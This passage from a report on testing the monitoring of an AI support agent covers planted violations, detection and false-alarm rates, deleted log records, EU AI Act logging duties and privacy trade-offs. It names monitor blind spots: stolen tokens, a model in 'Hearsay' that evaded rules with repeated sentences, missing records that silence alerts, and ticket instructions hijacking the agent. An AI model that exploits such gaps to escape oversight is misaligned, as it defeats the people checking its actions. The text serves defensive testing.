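A model may refuse to take some of these actions, or take them differently each time. For the first two rows, the harness can carry out a fixed request in place of the model's output, so the call is still recorded in the usual logs. If the tester used a separate script, the harness log would have no entry, and the test would imitate someone using a stolen token.

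The shop should also plant harmless actions that resemble violations and count any alert on them as a false alarm. Such actions include reading the buyer's record to deal with a damaged present, or replacing a secret after getting approval.

#### Measuring detection, delay and false alarms

The detection rate is the number of planted violations that caused the right alert, divided by the number planted. The shop should calculate it separately for each kind of violation. If its monitoring detected all 60 planted reads but none of 5 stolen tokens, the combined rate would be 92%, even though anybody using a stolen token would go unnoticed.

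A few successes prove little. If the monitor detects 3 of 3 violations, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above 37%. With 20 of 20, the figure rises to 86%:

0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37 and 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

This calculation assumes that the violations are independent and resemble real ones. A fixed rule responds the same way to 20 identical reads, so they count as little more than one test. The tester should vary the employee, the type of ticket, the time of day and the way the agent gets the data.

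To measure delay, the shop should record when the action happened, when its log entry arrived, when the alert fired, when somebody read it and when the agent's access stopped. In the refund loop example, a 15-minute delay cost $1,800, and these times would show whether to speed up log delivery or the staff's response. At least one test should take place at night or on a weekend, without warning the people on duty.

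To measure false alarms, the shop can count the alerts per day that turn out to be harmless and the alerts that its harmless test actions trigger. If it adds exemptions after seeing the results, it should measure the rate again on new data. In *Hearsay*, such exemptions made the old results look better than a fresh test might have.

Someone who didn't write the rules should choose the test violations. In a later round, that person should read the rules and try to evade them, as the model did in *Hearsay*. The model found the flaw by using repeated sentences, which a tester who only confirmed that the rules worked might never have tried.

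#### Deleting fields and entries

The shop should also test what happens when its records are incomplete. Zhao outlines such a test but hasn't run it. The tester starts with complete records that contain known violations, deletes fields, entries or a whole independent log, and then re-signs the shortened agent log. The tester counts the correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false accusations, and times each check.

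Fields and entries need separate tests because, in the terms that Nian and colleagues use, a log can cover an action without making it recoverable. Working on a copy of its logs, the invented shop could make these deletions:

| Deletion | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The customer number from one database read | An alert that the shop can't check this read |
| One refund from the harness log, which the tester then signs again | A mismatch with the payments log |
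| One hour of the authorization server's log | "Undecidable" for approvals in that hour, not a list of violations |
| A whole day of payments records | An alert that the records are missing, not a refund total of zero |

The last deletion is the most important to try, because the hourly refund rule never fires on an empty table. To detect missing records in normal operation, the shop can have a scheduled program read a test customer's record and update a test ticket every hour. If the log entry for either action doesn't arrive within the usual delay, somebody gets an alert. The payments log could have a similar check, for example with a $1 refund on a test order.

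Like the saved searches, these tests need repeating after any change to the agent or the logs. A short monthly test is also sensible, in case a vendor has changed something without telling anyone.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. According to the law's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor the system in use.

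This duty doesn't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed it, according to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that answers questions about kettles probably wouldn't.

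According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use high-risk systems will also have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Some vendors keep their logs for less than six months, so these companies may need their own copies.

Meeting the logging duty doesn't prove that an agent is under control. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. For instance, a list of approvals doesn't show that the approvers could understand the agent's actions or stop them. Detailed guidance is also late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards had appeared, and it concerns quality management rather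 than logging.

### The privacy cost of detailed logs

Each additional record of an agent's work may be another copy of customers' personal data. The ledger in *Hearsay* had to be at least 1.08 times as large as the records it checked, and the version the researchers built was 2.78 times as large. If the invented shop kept a similar ledger, it would have a second copy of every complaint, address and password that customers put in their tickets. The thief in the Drift case searched support data for such passwords.

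Logs also record what employees do. The support agent's records show when Maria signed in, which tickets she assigned and how quickly she approved refunds, so a manager could use them to monitor her. In the Commission's text, Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It also makes the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data-protection law, so a company can't treat the Act as permission to keep everything.

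Experts disagree about how much to record. Kainan and Hershman want session logs to be as complete as possible, including prompts, the model's reasoning, and the inputs and results of every tool call. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed its policy, with limits on who can read it and for how long. Investigators need the full text to find out whether instructions in a ticket hijacked the agent, but matching refunds each night requires only request numbers, order numbers and amounts.

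The invented shop can therefore keep two sets of records. It could store the short entries for a year and let the whole security team search them. It could encrypt the full prompts and tickets, keep them for 30 days, and require a second person's approval to open them. If an alert fired, staff would preserve the relevant tickets until the investigation ended. However, if the shop discovered a hijacking two months after it happened, it would know what the agent had done but might never find out why.
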